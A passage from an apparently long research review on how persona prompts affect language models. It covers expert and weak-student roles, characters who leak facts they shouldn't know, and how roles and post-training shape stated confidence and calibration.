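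Expert roles did better in this experiment than in the one by Basil and colleagues. They helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and how the researchers described the expert. Llama 3.1 70B benefited most. When another model wrote a suitable role for each question, such as an expert in ancient history, Llama's accuracy rose significantly on 37% of the tasks and never fell significantly. When the role was very specialized, such as an expert in Minoan civilization, Gemma 2 27B did worse on 22% of the tasks and better on 11%.

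The models' accuracy also rose with how much the person in the role should know, but only slightly. Each additional level of education raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 points, so the five steps from "uneducated" to "graduate-level education" added about 3.5 points in total. Each step toward the right field added 0.2 points, and each step toward a narrower specialty added 0.8. Among real people, a graduate education would matter far more on questions about chemistry or law.

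Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) had earlier found the same ranking by education in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, which tested 162 roles on seven models. They also tried 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" to measure how much accuracy varies with wording alone. Accuracy varied more across the 162 roles than across the paraphrases, so the content of a role affects accuracy. Expert roles did better than other roles on questions in their broad field, but no better than the model without a role. On narrower subjects, such as psychology questions for a psychologist, at least one expert role gave higher accuracy than no role in three of four cases.

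Averaged over three tests, the gap between the best and worst roles was 20.8 points in GPT-3.5 and 4.6 in GPT-4. Lennart Meincke, who worked on the study with Basil, told Knowledge at Wharton that roles matter less today than people assumed when chatbots first appeared. In the 2025 experiment, however, larger models were no less sensitive to names and colors than smaller ones. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details reduced this sensitivity in those with at least 70 billion parameters, but smaller models did worse with the instruction.

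### Expert roles that lower accuracy

The clearest losses from expert roles come from Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, their main comparison showed a drop from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a minimal expert role and 66.3% with a detailed one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by model. The last two models learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1:

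| Model | No role | Matching expert | Average of twelve roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

Every model was less accurate with a matching expert role than with no role. The twelve roles also included a critic, a safety monitor and experts in other fields, yet the matching expert beat their average by more than a point only in Qwen2.5 7B. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from having any role.

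Hu and colleagues suggest that a role makes a model better at following instructions but worse at recalling facts. This would explain why longer descriptions did more harm, but testing it would require comparing roles with equally long instructions that don't mention a person.

The largest losses probably occurred because the model failed to give a valid answer rather than because it imitated a less knowledgeable author. With a matching expert role, Llama's score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% that an author who knew nothing would be expected to get by guessing among four options. The role may have led the model to discuss the question without choosing an option in the required form. Something similar may have happened in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), in which Phi-3 Mini got 48.0% of a set of medical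 exam questions right when asked directly and 26.5% when told to answer as a practicing physician. The physician role was the worst of the prompt styles across all five small models.

Some errors do look like failures of reasoning. When Hu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, it correctly answered 35/36. When it was given the role of a mathematician, its answer counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one. A single example proves little, but it shows how a model can do worse in an expert's role than without one.

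### More depth, less clarity

Expert roles have more consistent effects on how answers read. In the main comparison by Hu and colleagues, a language model rated open-ended answers higher with expert roles in five of eight categories, including writing, role-play and science. One writing task was to ask a supervisor for feedback on a report. With the role of a writing expert, the model added a subject line and a list of specific questions, and its rating rose from 7 to 9 out of 10. However, the writing expert role raised the average writing score by only 0.1 in Qwen2.5 7B, and lowered it by 0.15 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.6 in Mistral 7B.

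Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Another model scored several qualities of the answers separately, from 1 to 5. In the best of their three methods, an automatic system picked a suitable expert role for each question. Compared with using no role, this raised the average score for depth from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 4.05 to 4.01.

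Giving the model the chosen expert role raised overall scores slightly when people wanted advice, for example about chest pain, but lowered them when people wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation. Answers with roles were also longer and had more technical terms and caveats, which a judge may interpret as depth even if the answer adds no knowledge.

Newer models gave similar results with requests from real users. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected conversations in which people had assigned a chatbot a role, then tested eight models on the same tasks with and without it. The table shows the change in percentage points for four of the models:

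| Model | Depth | Correct claims about the subject | Explicit instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |

Correctness rose in seven of the eight models, a more favorable result for expert roles than the multiple-choice results. However, language models scored correctness using checklists, and expert-sounding prose may have influenced them, much as the style of competent analysis did in section 5. The losses in the last column are more certain because a computer program checked whether the models followed instructions, such as to avoid commas or reply in a certain format. These losses could even be a sign of author imitation, since a model imitating a cardiologist who writes clinical guidelines would tend to use commas even when told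 not to.

### Task and wording

These experiments have different results partly because they measure different things. On a multiple-choice test, only the chosen option counts, and a good model may already choose as well as it can without a role. In an open-ended answer, a role can also affect what the model includes and how much it explains, and judges can reward those differences.

A role can also change which answer a model leans toward. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical models on deciding whether a patient should stay home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The emergency physician and emergency nurse roles raised accuracy by about 20 points among emergency patients with suspected strokes, but lowered it by about 10 points in primary-care cases. Averaged over all cases, the roles seemed to make only a modest difference.

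A tendency to recommend emergency care more often could produce both effects. It would raise accuracy on suspected strokes, many of which are presumably emergencies, and lower it on routine cases, even if the model's medical knowledge stayed the same. In the terms of section 2, the role would change the model's assumed prevalence of emergencies but not the reliability of its judgment. This fits the author-mixture account, because emergency physicians see more emergencies. Since a role could have this effect, a gain in accuracy on one set of patients is poor evidence that the role has made a model more expert.

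The wording of the role matters too. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, longer role descriptions lowered accuracy more but also improved the quality of open-ended answers more. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that roles written for the individual question helped the models they tested, while a generic "expert in physics" brought no significant gain on average. Basil and colleagues found that a role can change accuracy on individual questions considerably, in both directions, even when its average effect is close to zero. An experiment with a few hundred questions and one phrasing can therefore easily find a small gain or a small loss.

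Models also differ in how strongly they respond to any role. Hu and colleagues report that, when given a role, models trained more heavily to obey the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) lost more accuracy on MMLU and improved more on tests of refusing harmful requests.

### Playing a weak student

The novice side is a stricter test of the account, because a model has plenty of room to do worse. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, asked seven models to solve math word problems as a middle school student who was either strong or weak in math. At first they described the student in a single sentence, but the two roles produced identical output. They then wrote a detailed profile of the weak student, who struggles with mental arithmetic, counts on fingers and gets anxious, and told the models to make realistic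 mistakes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 100 problems, averaged over three runs. For the last column, the researchers asked each model to check whether its answer suited the weak student and revise it:

| Model | No role | Strong student | Weak student | Weak student, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 78.0 | 46.3 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 94.0 | 79.3 | 49.7 |
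| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 97.0 | 79.3 | 74.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 97.7 | 74.0 | 27.0 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The strong student did about as well as the model without a role, as one would expect if the models already answered like strong students. The weak student's results have no such simple explanation. OpenAI's o1 answered 99% of the problems correctly in either role, yet its reasoning read quite differently, and a judge rated the contrast 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3. It had adopted the student's manner without the student's difficulties. (Section 8 covers what roles do to stated confidence.)

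Claude 3.5 Sonnet could make mistakes when playing a weak student, but the number depended on the procedure. Playing the same student, it was right 74% of the time with the description alone, 93% when the prompt also included an example of a weak student's work, and 27% after revising its answers. The three figures should have been closer if it had been drawing on a stable estimate of what such a student knows. It seems instead to have solved the problems and then added errors at a different rate under each procedure.

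Senthil Kumar and colleagues had no real students for comparison. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used a reading test that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had taken, with 750 questions about 156 short texts. They told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader in Norway and added that the student might not always be right. One half of the pupils, whose answers served as the standard, averaged 68.7%, and the other half averaged 66.1%. The models' scores were much higher:

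| Test taker | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Pupils | 68.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% |

The models also failed to reproduce the spread of the pupils' scores. Random guessing, which averaged 37.8%, produced a distribution of scores closer to the pupils' than any model did. Writing the instructions in Norwegian didn't solve the problem.

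Balog and Bakken sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favors common answers too weakly to explain scores of 96% to 98%. Section 3 suggests a possible defense of the models, that a predictor that always chose the pupils' most common answer would score higher than a typical pupil because the pupils' scattered mistakes would cancel out. But on a question that 69% of pupils answer correctly, sampling at 0.7 would raise the probability of the right answer only to 76% if there were one wrong answer, and to 83% if there were three equally common ones.

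Limiting the information the models could use worked better than describing the child. Balog and Bakken had a model extract a limited number of statements from a text, as a stand-in for a child's working memory, and then answer from those statements alone. This brought the simulated scores significantly closer to the real ones.

### Characters who know too much

In a reading test, it can be hard to tell whether a model has ignored the role or just finds the questions too easy. The test is clearer when the character cannot know a particular fact. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote scenes in which a character hears a language they don't know or is too far away to hear what is said. In one, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks the character, who speaks no Spanish, what they said. The model can read the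 Spanish sentence because it is in the prompt.

Each scene had a counterpart with a different object and place. Zhang measured how often the character mentioned the fact from its own scene, then subtracted how often it mentioned the counterpart's fact, which it could only have guessed. Across 11 open models with up to 40 billion parameters, the difference was 67 percentage points when the character could not understand the speech and 72 points when it could not hear it.

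When asked separately whether the character understood the speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where a model answered correctly, the hidden fact still leaked at a rate of 68 points. For example, one reply stated that the character couldn't understand a word but also mentioned an envelope and a parking lot.

Several recent commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had leak rates of 9 points or less in the main tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked at 26 points in the language scenes, but at only 3 when it reasoned for longer. Models can therefore keep a character ignorant, though the ability can be fragile. Gemma 4 31B went from no leaks to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information. Giving the models only what the character could observe stopped the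 leaks.

Leaving a fact out of a prompt does not remove it from a model that learned it in training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, studied the effect of such knowledge on simulated survey respondents played by GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models. They wrote in the prompt that the respondent had never heard of a certain real product, substance or organization. The respondents never claimed to know it when asked, but they rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than invented items with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk.

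This gap could partly reflect the names, because someone who has never heard of psyllium husk may still find it a more natural name than "Psyllyer humb". The results for items with a bad reputation are harder to explain this way. Respondents rated real household chemicals with documented hazards 0.57 points lower than invented ones when asked about the hazard. They rated brands with a bad reputation 0.63 points higher than invented brands when asked whether they would buy them. Lee and colleagues suggest that factual knowledge and mere familiarity both affect the ratings, in proportions that depend on the question.

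Ignorance may be harder to maintain over a whole conversation. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, analyzed 130 conversations in which teachers practiced with simulated elementary pupils, each with specified misconceptions. They chose conversations in which the pupil had departed from its profile at least once. The pupil showed knowledge or methods it should have lacked in 67% of the departures in the subtraction exercise, 55% in science and 37% in addition.

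Xu and colleagues then gave five configurations of GPT models the teachers' remarks that had led to such lapses. With GPT-5.3, the lapse recurred in 62% of the subtraction cases when the model was given only the remark, and in 70% to 90% when it was also given the earlier conversation. They suggest that a model in a conversation must both preserve a misconception and respond helpfully to a teacher trying to correct it.

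More capable models generally had fewer lapses in this experiment, but in the reading test they were less like real pupils. The instructions may explain the difference. A more capable model can follow a profile that specifies a pupil's misconception, but when told to answer as "a typical fifth-grader", it has to estimate which questions such a child would get wrong. More reasoning did not consistently reduce lapses. GPT-5.5 had slightly more of them in conversations when it reasoned at length than when it did not.

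### Voice and knowledge as separate traits

The mixture equation of section 1 treats the author as a single variable, but an author's voice v and knowledge k can vary separately. Writing them out gives

p(u | c) = Σ p(u | c, v, k) p(k | c, v) p(v | c),

where the sum runs over voices and levels of knowledge. A role prompt changes p(v | c), the probability of each voice. It affects accuracy only to the extent that p(k | c, v), the knowledge the model associates with a voice, also changes. In text by real fifth-graders, a child's voice comes with a child's knowledge. In the experiments above, voices changed easily, but knowledge changed little or in ways that depended on the procedure. Taking on an author's voice does not reliably impose that author's knowledge.

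One reason may be that post-training sets much of the mixture before the prompt assigns a role (section 9). A model that has learned to give correct answers in one assistant's voice may keep giving them when it adopts another voice.

Another possible reason is that the text role prompts resemble may come from writers who know more than their characters, such as a novelist writing a child's dialogue or an adult pretending to be a toddler. A model that imitates such a writer would reproduce a weak student's hesitations and the mistakes that an adult thinks to include. When Zhang asked models to write a line as the scene's author instead of as the character, the hidden fact leaked almost as often. This explanation preserves the author-mixture account but makes it harder to test, since one can attribute almost any result to some kind of author.

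All the models in the role experiments above had been post-trained, so comparing base models with their post-trained versions would help to separate these explanations. Kang and colleagues, who favor base models for simulating people, write that both kinds of model struggle to "unknow" what they have learned. But they think base models reproduce many typical human misconceptions and faulty methods, though usually less often than people do. They give no measurements.

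Other experiments with base models used cues in the context instead of roles. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples (section 4), and 4chan's web address lowered a base model's accuracy by up to three points (section 5). Base models therefore respond to signs of a less reliable author, but this doesn't show that they would reproduce a fifth-grader's level of knowledge.

Kang and colleagues propose using a second model to estimate how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact. The simulation would use the fact with that probability and otherwise try again without it. The simulated person's knowledge would then come from this separate estimate instead of from the voice, which should have implied it.

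A more direct test of the account would give a base model several pages of one fifth-grader's real answers, then a new question from the same exam. If the model's accuracy fell to about the fifth-grader's level, while a post-trained version given the same pages still answered nearly everything correctly, post-training would be the likely cause of the difficulty in imitating a novice. If both versions scored far above the fifth-grader, the difficulty would already be present after pretraining.

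## How assigned roles change stated confidence

If a role changes a model's voice but not its knowledge (section 7), it can ruin the model's calibration. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right whatever its role, but states the confidence that suits the role. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Role | Correct answers | Average stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
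| Expert | 60% | 85% | +25 points |
| Layperson | 60% | 40% | −20 points |

The expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it is at least 0.25 for the expert and 0.20 for the layperson. If the assigned role changed the model's knowledge as well as its stated confidence, the model might answer 85% of the questions correctly as an expert and 40% as a layperson, and its average confidence would match its accuracy in both roles.

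A role can worsen calibration without affecting discrimination. If the expert role adds 15 points to every stated confidence, right answers still get higher confidence than wrong ones as often as before. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence is uninformative and 1 when every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one.

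### Rating an expert and a layperson

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested how Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet responded when assigned the role of an expert in the subject, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. The multiple-choice questions covered physics, chemistry and biology, at high school and college level from MMLU and at expert level from GPQA. In one prompt, the model answered ten questions in its role. In a separate prompt, it saw the same questions and only estimated how many answers would be right.

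All three models overestimated their accuracy in the expert role and underestimated it in the layperson role, though their accuracy was about the same in every role. Llama and GPT-4o also underestimated their accuracy in the role of a randomly chosen person, while Claude's estimates in that role were closer to its accuracy.

Xu and colleagues summarize this with an overplacement score,

(C_role − A_role) − (C_self − A_self),

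where C is the estimated and A the actual percentage of correct answers, with the role and without it. In the invented example, the expert scores (85 − 60) − (70 − 60) = 15 points and the layperson −30. When accuracy is the same with and without the role, it cancels out, and the score is just the difference between two estimates. It then says nothing about whether either estimate is calibrated. The name is also confusing, because overplacement in psychology usually means overrating oneself compared with others, whereas a positive score here means that the model overrates the other person more than itself.

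A more serious problem is that the prompts asked the model to estimate someone else's score, not its own. To collect answers, Xu and colleagues told the model that it was an expert or a layperson. To collect estimates, they described a person called A who was an expert or a layperson, and asked how many questions A could answer. They then compared that estimate with the model's own score. Since people without training in the subject do badly on GPQA (section 7), a low estimate may be quite accurate for a layperson. The experiment shows that the models expect experts to outscore laypeople, but not that a model playing an expert overrates its own answers.

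A second experiment in the same paper is a better test of whether a role changes a model's rating of itself. Xu and colleagues assigned each model a race, gender and age group, and asked how many questions "you" could answer, though a model could still take "you" to mean the character. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores in every group, and more so as women than as men. GPT-4o's estimates hardly varied. Accuracy again changed little. The results for race are hard to use because the paper describes the Asian role as more confident than the others in one place and as underconfident in another.

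### "Confident GPT" and "cautious GPT"

In an earlier experiment, the assigned role had almost no effect. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, put either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT" before a prompt that asked ChatGPT to reason step by step, answer a question and state its confidence. The confident version had a calibration error of 0.274 and an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.281 and 0.59 for the cautious version. The two sets of confidence scores looked nearly the same, and Xiong and colleagues report no significant effect on accuracy.

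The confident version had little room to raise stated confidence. It was right 71% of the time, so if it was overconfident throughout, a calibration error of 0.274 implies an average stated confidence of about 98%. This upper limit can't explain why the cautious version didn't lower stated confidence.

The two studies use different kinds of roles. "Expert" and "layperson" describe how much someone knows, which directly affects how many questions they will get right, whereas "cautious" describes a temperament. A cautious person who has just worked through a problem may still be sure of the answer.

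Another difference between the two studies is that Xiong and colleagues asked for an answer and a confidence score together, while Xu and colleagues asked for the estimate alone. This affects stated confidence even when the model has no assigned role. On the GPQA chemistry questions, GPT-4o's estimate of its accuracy was 69% when it also had to answer the questions and 51% when it only gave the estimate. Its actual accuracy was 38% to 39% in both cases.

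More explicit instructions do change the confidence that models state. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) told models to be very cautious and "assign low confidence to most of your answers". On an object-counting task, GPT-3.5 normally gave 100% confidence to answers that were right only half the time. With the instruction, about 90% of the answers it rated at 100% were right, as were about 10% of those it rated at 10%. The model lowered its confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones, so it must have had some information about its errors that the ordinary prompt did not bring out.

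A model's stated confidence also depends on whose answer it is rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models and found that they assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers attributed to a user. Xu and colleagues' comparison of the model with person A therefore changes both the expertise and whose performance the model is rating.

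A cleaner experiment would have a model answer questions as an expert or a layperson, rate its confidence in each answer, and separately predict how well a real expert or layperson would do. If the confidence ratings rose and fell with the predictions while accuracy stayed the same across roles, the role would have changed the stated confidence as in the invented table.

### Newer tests of roles

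Newer studies have examined related effects without running that experiment. Abdullahi and colleagues measured calibration from the probabilities that five medical models gave to each option. Emergency physician and nurse roles improved calibration by about 20 points in emergency cases and worsened it in primary care. Accuracy also improved in emergency cases and worsened in primary care, so this effect differs from the one in the table, where accuracy stays fixed.

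They also compared a "bold" with a "cautious" emergency physician. In one 72-billion-parameter model, the cautious version rated 72% of cases as urgent and the bold version 69%, but in two other models the bold version rated more cases as urgent. This comparison measures willingness to take risks rather than confidence in an answer, but it agrees with the ChatGPT result that assigning a temperament is an unreliable way to control a model.

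*Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) gave models personalities and had them judge the relevance of texts. Most of the models, especially the larger ones, were overconfident.

Expert roles can also affect a model's hedging and its numerical confidence differently. Xiao and colleagues found caveats in answers with these roles (section 7). Real experts often write this way, qualifying claims that they are more likely than a layperson to get right. A model that imitated experts well could hedge more and still state higher confidence numbers.

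### Tracing stated confidence to training text

How confident people sound depends on more than how sure they are. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that people hedge more when speaking to someone of higher status, and often round numbers to signal that they are approximate. A model trained on such text could learn when people usually say "90%" without learning to check its own answer. Xiong and colleagues suspected this kind of imitation because the models' confidence figures were mostly multiples of five between 80% and 100%.

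Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the source of stated confidence in the training data. They mainly studied OLMo models, whose developers have published that data, on about 4,800 questions from five benchmarks. For each question, they did the following:

1. They had the model answer and then state the probability that its answer was right.
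2. They used a keyword search to find ten training documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability and the model's reply.
3. They estimated each document's influence by comparing two gradients, one for the document and one for the whole exchange. If the gradients are similar, training on the document pushes the model toward producing that exchange.
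4. They compared every document in the first set with every document in the second and counted how often each set had more influence.

Dividing the first set's wins by the second's gives a ratio that is above 1 when documents about the question have more influence, and below 1 when documents about confidence do. The third column converts the ratio to a percentage:

| Model | Ratio | Comparisons won by documents about the question | Ratio with the stated number left out |
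|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 13B | 0.78 | 44% | 0.75 |
| OLMo2 7B | 1.42 | 59% | 1.41 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.16 | 54% | 1.17 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2 13B may imitate the language of certainty instead of basing its confidence on relevant content. Some of the influential documents had little in common with the question beyond the word "confidence". The result also suggests that larger models don't necessarily rely more on content, but comparing one 13-billion-parameter model with two smaller ones can't establish a trend.

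The last column of the table weakens the main conclusion. If removing the stated number from the exchange hardly changes the result, the ratio explains little about why the model gave 90% rather than 60%. It mostly measures which documents resemble the rest of the exchange, including the question and the standard request for a probability. Xia and colleagues instead take the small differences as a sign that the method is robust. They acknowledge that the keyword search may also miss relevant documents that use different words. Even without these problems, a document about the right subject could teach a model to sound sure about that subject without helping it tell when its answers are wrong.

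### What a model computes before it states a number

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the source inside the model. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, they tested whether a model computes its confidence only when asked or already has an estimate when it finishes answering. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, which was reasonably well calibrated on trivia questions, with a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

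Researchers found the model's confidence estimate at the line break immediately after the answer. The model reads from left to right, so its internal activity there cannot depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. When they copied this activity from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence questions did not have this effect. The activity also predicted the stated number better than token probabilities alone. The number therefore depends partly on an assessment of the particular answer, not just on what suits the conversation.

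The confidence a model states may be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two probes on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. But the two probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the model's internal activity, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

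Miao and Ungar interpret this as a failure to use information that the model already has. Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence for that than they may seem, because difficulty can affect several parts of a model's activity at once, so two probes could read different parts and still rise and fall together. Their steering results are easier to interpret. Using 11 prompts that called for different levels of confidence, they compared a model's activity when it stated high and low confidence about the same question, which leaves out differences between easy and hard questions. Adding or subtracting the resulting direction moved Mistral 7B's average confidence on math problems from 23% to 99%. This direction works like a control for how confident the model sounds, whatever the question, and a role might also affect that kind of control.

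A model's stated probabilities can be informative but poorly calibrated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that predicts events. The model's stated probabilities and an internal probe separated right from wrong forecasts equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.76. But forecasts that the model rated at 93% were right only 70% of the time, and the calibration error was 0.093 for the stated probabilities, compared with 0.044 for the probe. Rescaling the stated probabilities could correct much of this miscalibration.

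In other models, the stated numbers contain almost no information to rescale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B stated nearly maximal confidence in 98% of its trivia answers, with an AUROC of 0.55. Probes of its internal activity reached 0.62 to 0.84. Cacioli then trained the model to state a number based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. The first attempt failed because nearly all the training examples had high confidence. After Cacioli added questions that the model usually got wrong, its AUROC rose to 0.77, while a copy trained on shuffled numbers stayed at chance. The improved model made only a rough distinction, almost always stating either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

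Frontier models have this problem too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six of them on guessing an author's age. In five, stated confidence either didn't help predict whether an answer was right or was higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed so much between models that a confidence score was a better clue to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was right.

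### Numbers, hedges and refusals

If a model had a single sense of uncertainty, it should affect the model's numerical confidence, its choice of words and whether it says "I don't know". *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested the link between numerical confidence and saying "I don't know". A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it was shown its answer and chose either to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". The model had not been told about this choice when it rated its confidence.

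In four models that answered without reasoning first, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.20. For token probabilities, the median difference was 0.02. Four reasoning models showed a similar pattern.

Stated confidence could predict refusals very well even if it were a noisy estimate of correctness, because a model might withhold every answer below a certain confidence. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with token probabilities. What remained still predicted refusals but hardly predicted correctness. It may be an inclination to stand by an answer, or an error that affects both stated confidence and the decision to refuse.

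Steering Gemma 4 along a direction derived from stated confidence also changed how often it refused, so confidence and refusal share at least part of an internal signal. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* adds hedging words to the comparison and finds less overlap. It tested Qwen3 4B on puzzles. In one, a stamp is in one of three cases, and the model is told only that one of them is empty. When the answer was uncertain, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time if it could hedge, 27% if it could say "I don't know" and 80% if it had to choose a number from 1 to 5.

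The researchers then found 20 internal features that pushed the model toward words such as "might" and made them three times as strong:

| Form of confidence | Overconfident errors | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | 34 | about 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Number from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

The same features affected hedges strongly, refusals to some extent and numbers hardly at all. This is compatible with the Gemma result, which involved a different model and started from numbers instead of hedges. The numerical test may also understate the overlap. Its prompt asked for the model's confidence in the answer but not for the answer itself, so a 5 could mean high confidence that the answer couldn't be determined. The puzzles also test whether a model can identify what the given facts imply, which is easier to check than whether it remembers a fact correctly.

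### An author's manner or the model's own uncertainty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time, and that their overconfidence grew as questions became harder, as it does in people. The models may not have learned this pattern from human text, because any noisy estimate that responds too little to difficulty would produce it.

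Evidence of imitation is stronger when confidence changes with the supposed speaker while accuracy stays the same. Llama and Claude showed this pattern when assigned gender roles, and the clustering on round numbers is easiest to explain as a habit learned from text. The higher estimates for experts are not this kind of evidence, because the models were rating somebody else. The traced training documents are weak evidence at best.

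A model's stated confidence is evidence that it uses its own uncertainty only if the number depends on the particular answer and helps predict whether that answer is right. In Gemma 3 27B, the swaps establish that the number depends on the answer, and an AUROC of 0.71 supports the claim that it helps predict correctness. GPT-3.5's improved ratings in the counting task and the forecasting model's probabilities also suggest that these models have some access to their own uncertainty. The probes of Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, show only that the model contains this information, since its stated numbers barely reflected it before further training.

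Most of these experiments studied either roles or internal signals. Studying both together would show whether a role changes the model's estimate of its own accuracy or only how it expresses confidence. If an expert role raised stated confidence but the output of a correctness probe stayed the same, only the expression would have changed. If the probe's output rose too, the role would have changed the model's estimate, and researchers could then check whether its answers had improved enough to justify the increase.

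## Confidence and honesty after training one assistant voice

Post-training teaches a model to answer as a helpful assistant in almost every conversation, even when the prompt doesn't assign that role. In the mixture equation of section 1, this makes one author, the assistant, likely whatever the context.

The invented population of section 4 shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose developers train a model on ten answers, each of which an informed author would write with probability 0.9 and an uninformed author with probability 0.5. If training worked like Bayes' rule and the answers were independent, each answer would multiply the odds of an informed author by 1.8, and all ten would raise the weight of informed authors from 20% to 99%.

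Training changes the prior for every conversation, so a single cue of ignorance in a prompt would have little effect. This may be why novice roles often lowered accuracy so little (section 7).

### A narrower range of authors

Kang and colleagues tested how far post-training moves models away from the human mixture. They compared seven base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families (7 to 24 billion parameters) with their post-trained versions. Each model wrote a person's next message in conversations from five collections: Reddit threads, two sets of chats between people and AI assistants (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), and two sets in which people booked services or planned a trip (MultiWOZ and DialOp). The researchers instructed the post-trained models to continue as the user.

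The first measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 13 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. A model that has learned how people write should find human messages about as surprising as its own. The second measure, MAUVE, compares a set of human messages with a set of generated ones, and a score of 1 means that they are statistically indistinguishable. These are the results for Reddit, with the base model's figure first and the post-trained model's second:

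| Model | Perplexity of human messages | Perplexity of its own messages | Similarity to human messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 / 23 | 19 / 7 | 0.97 / 0.69 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11 / 13 | 17 / 10 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15 / 37 | 18 / 3 | 0.96 / 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13 / 32 | 16 / 3 | 0.97 / 0.77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14 / 130 | 23 / 4 | 0.96 / 0.75 |
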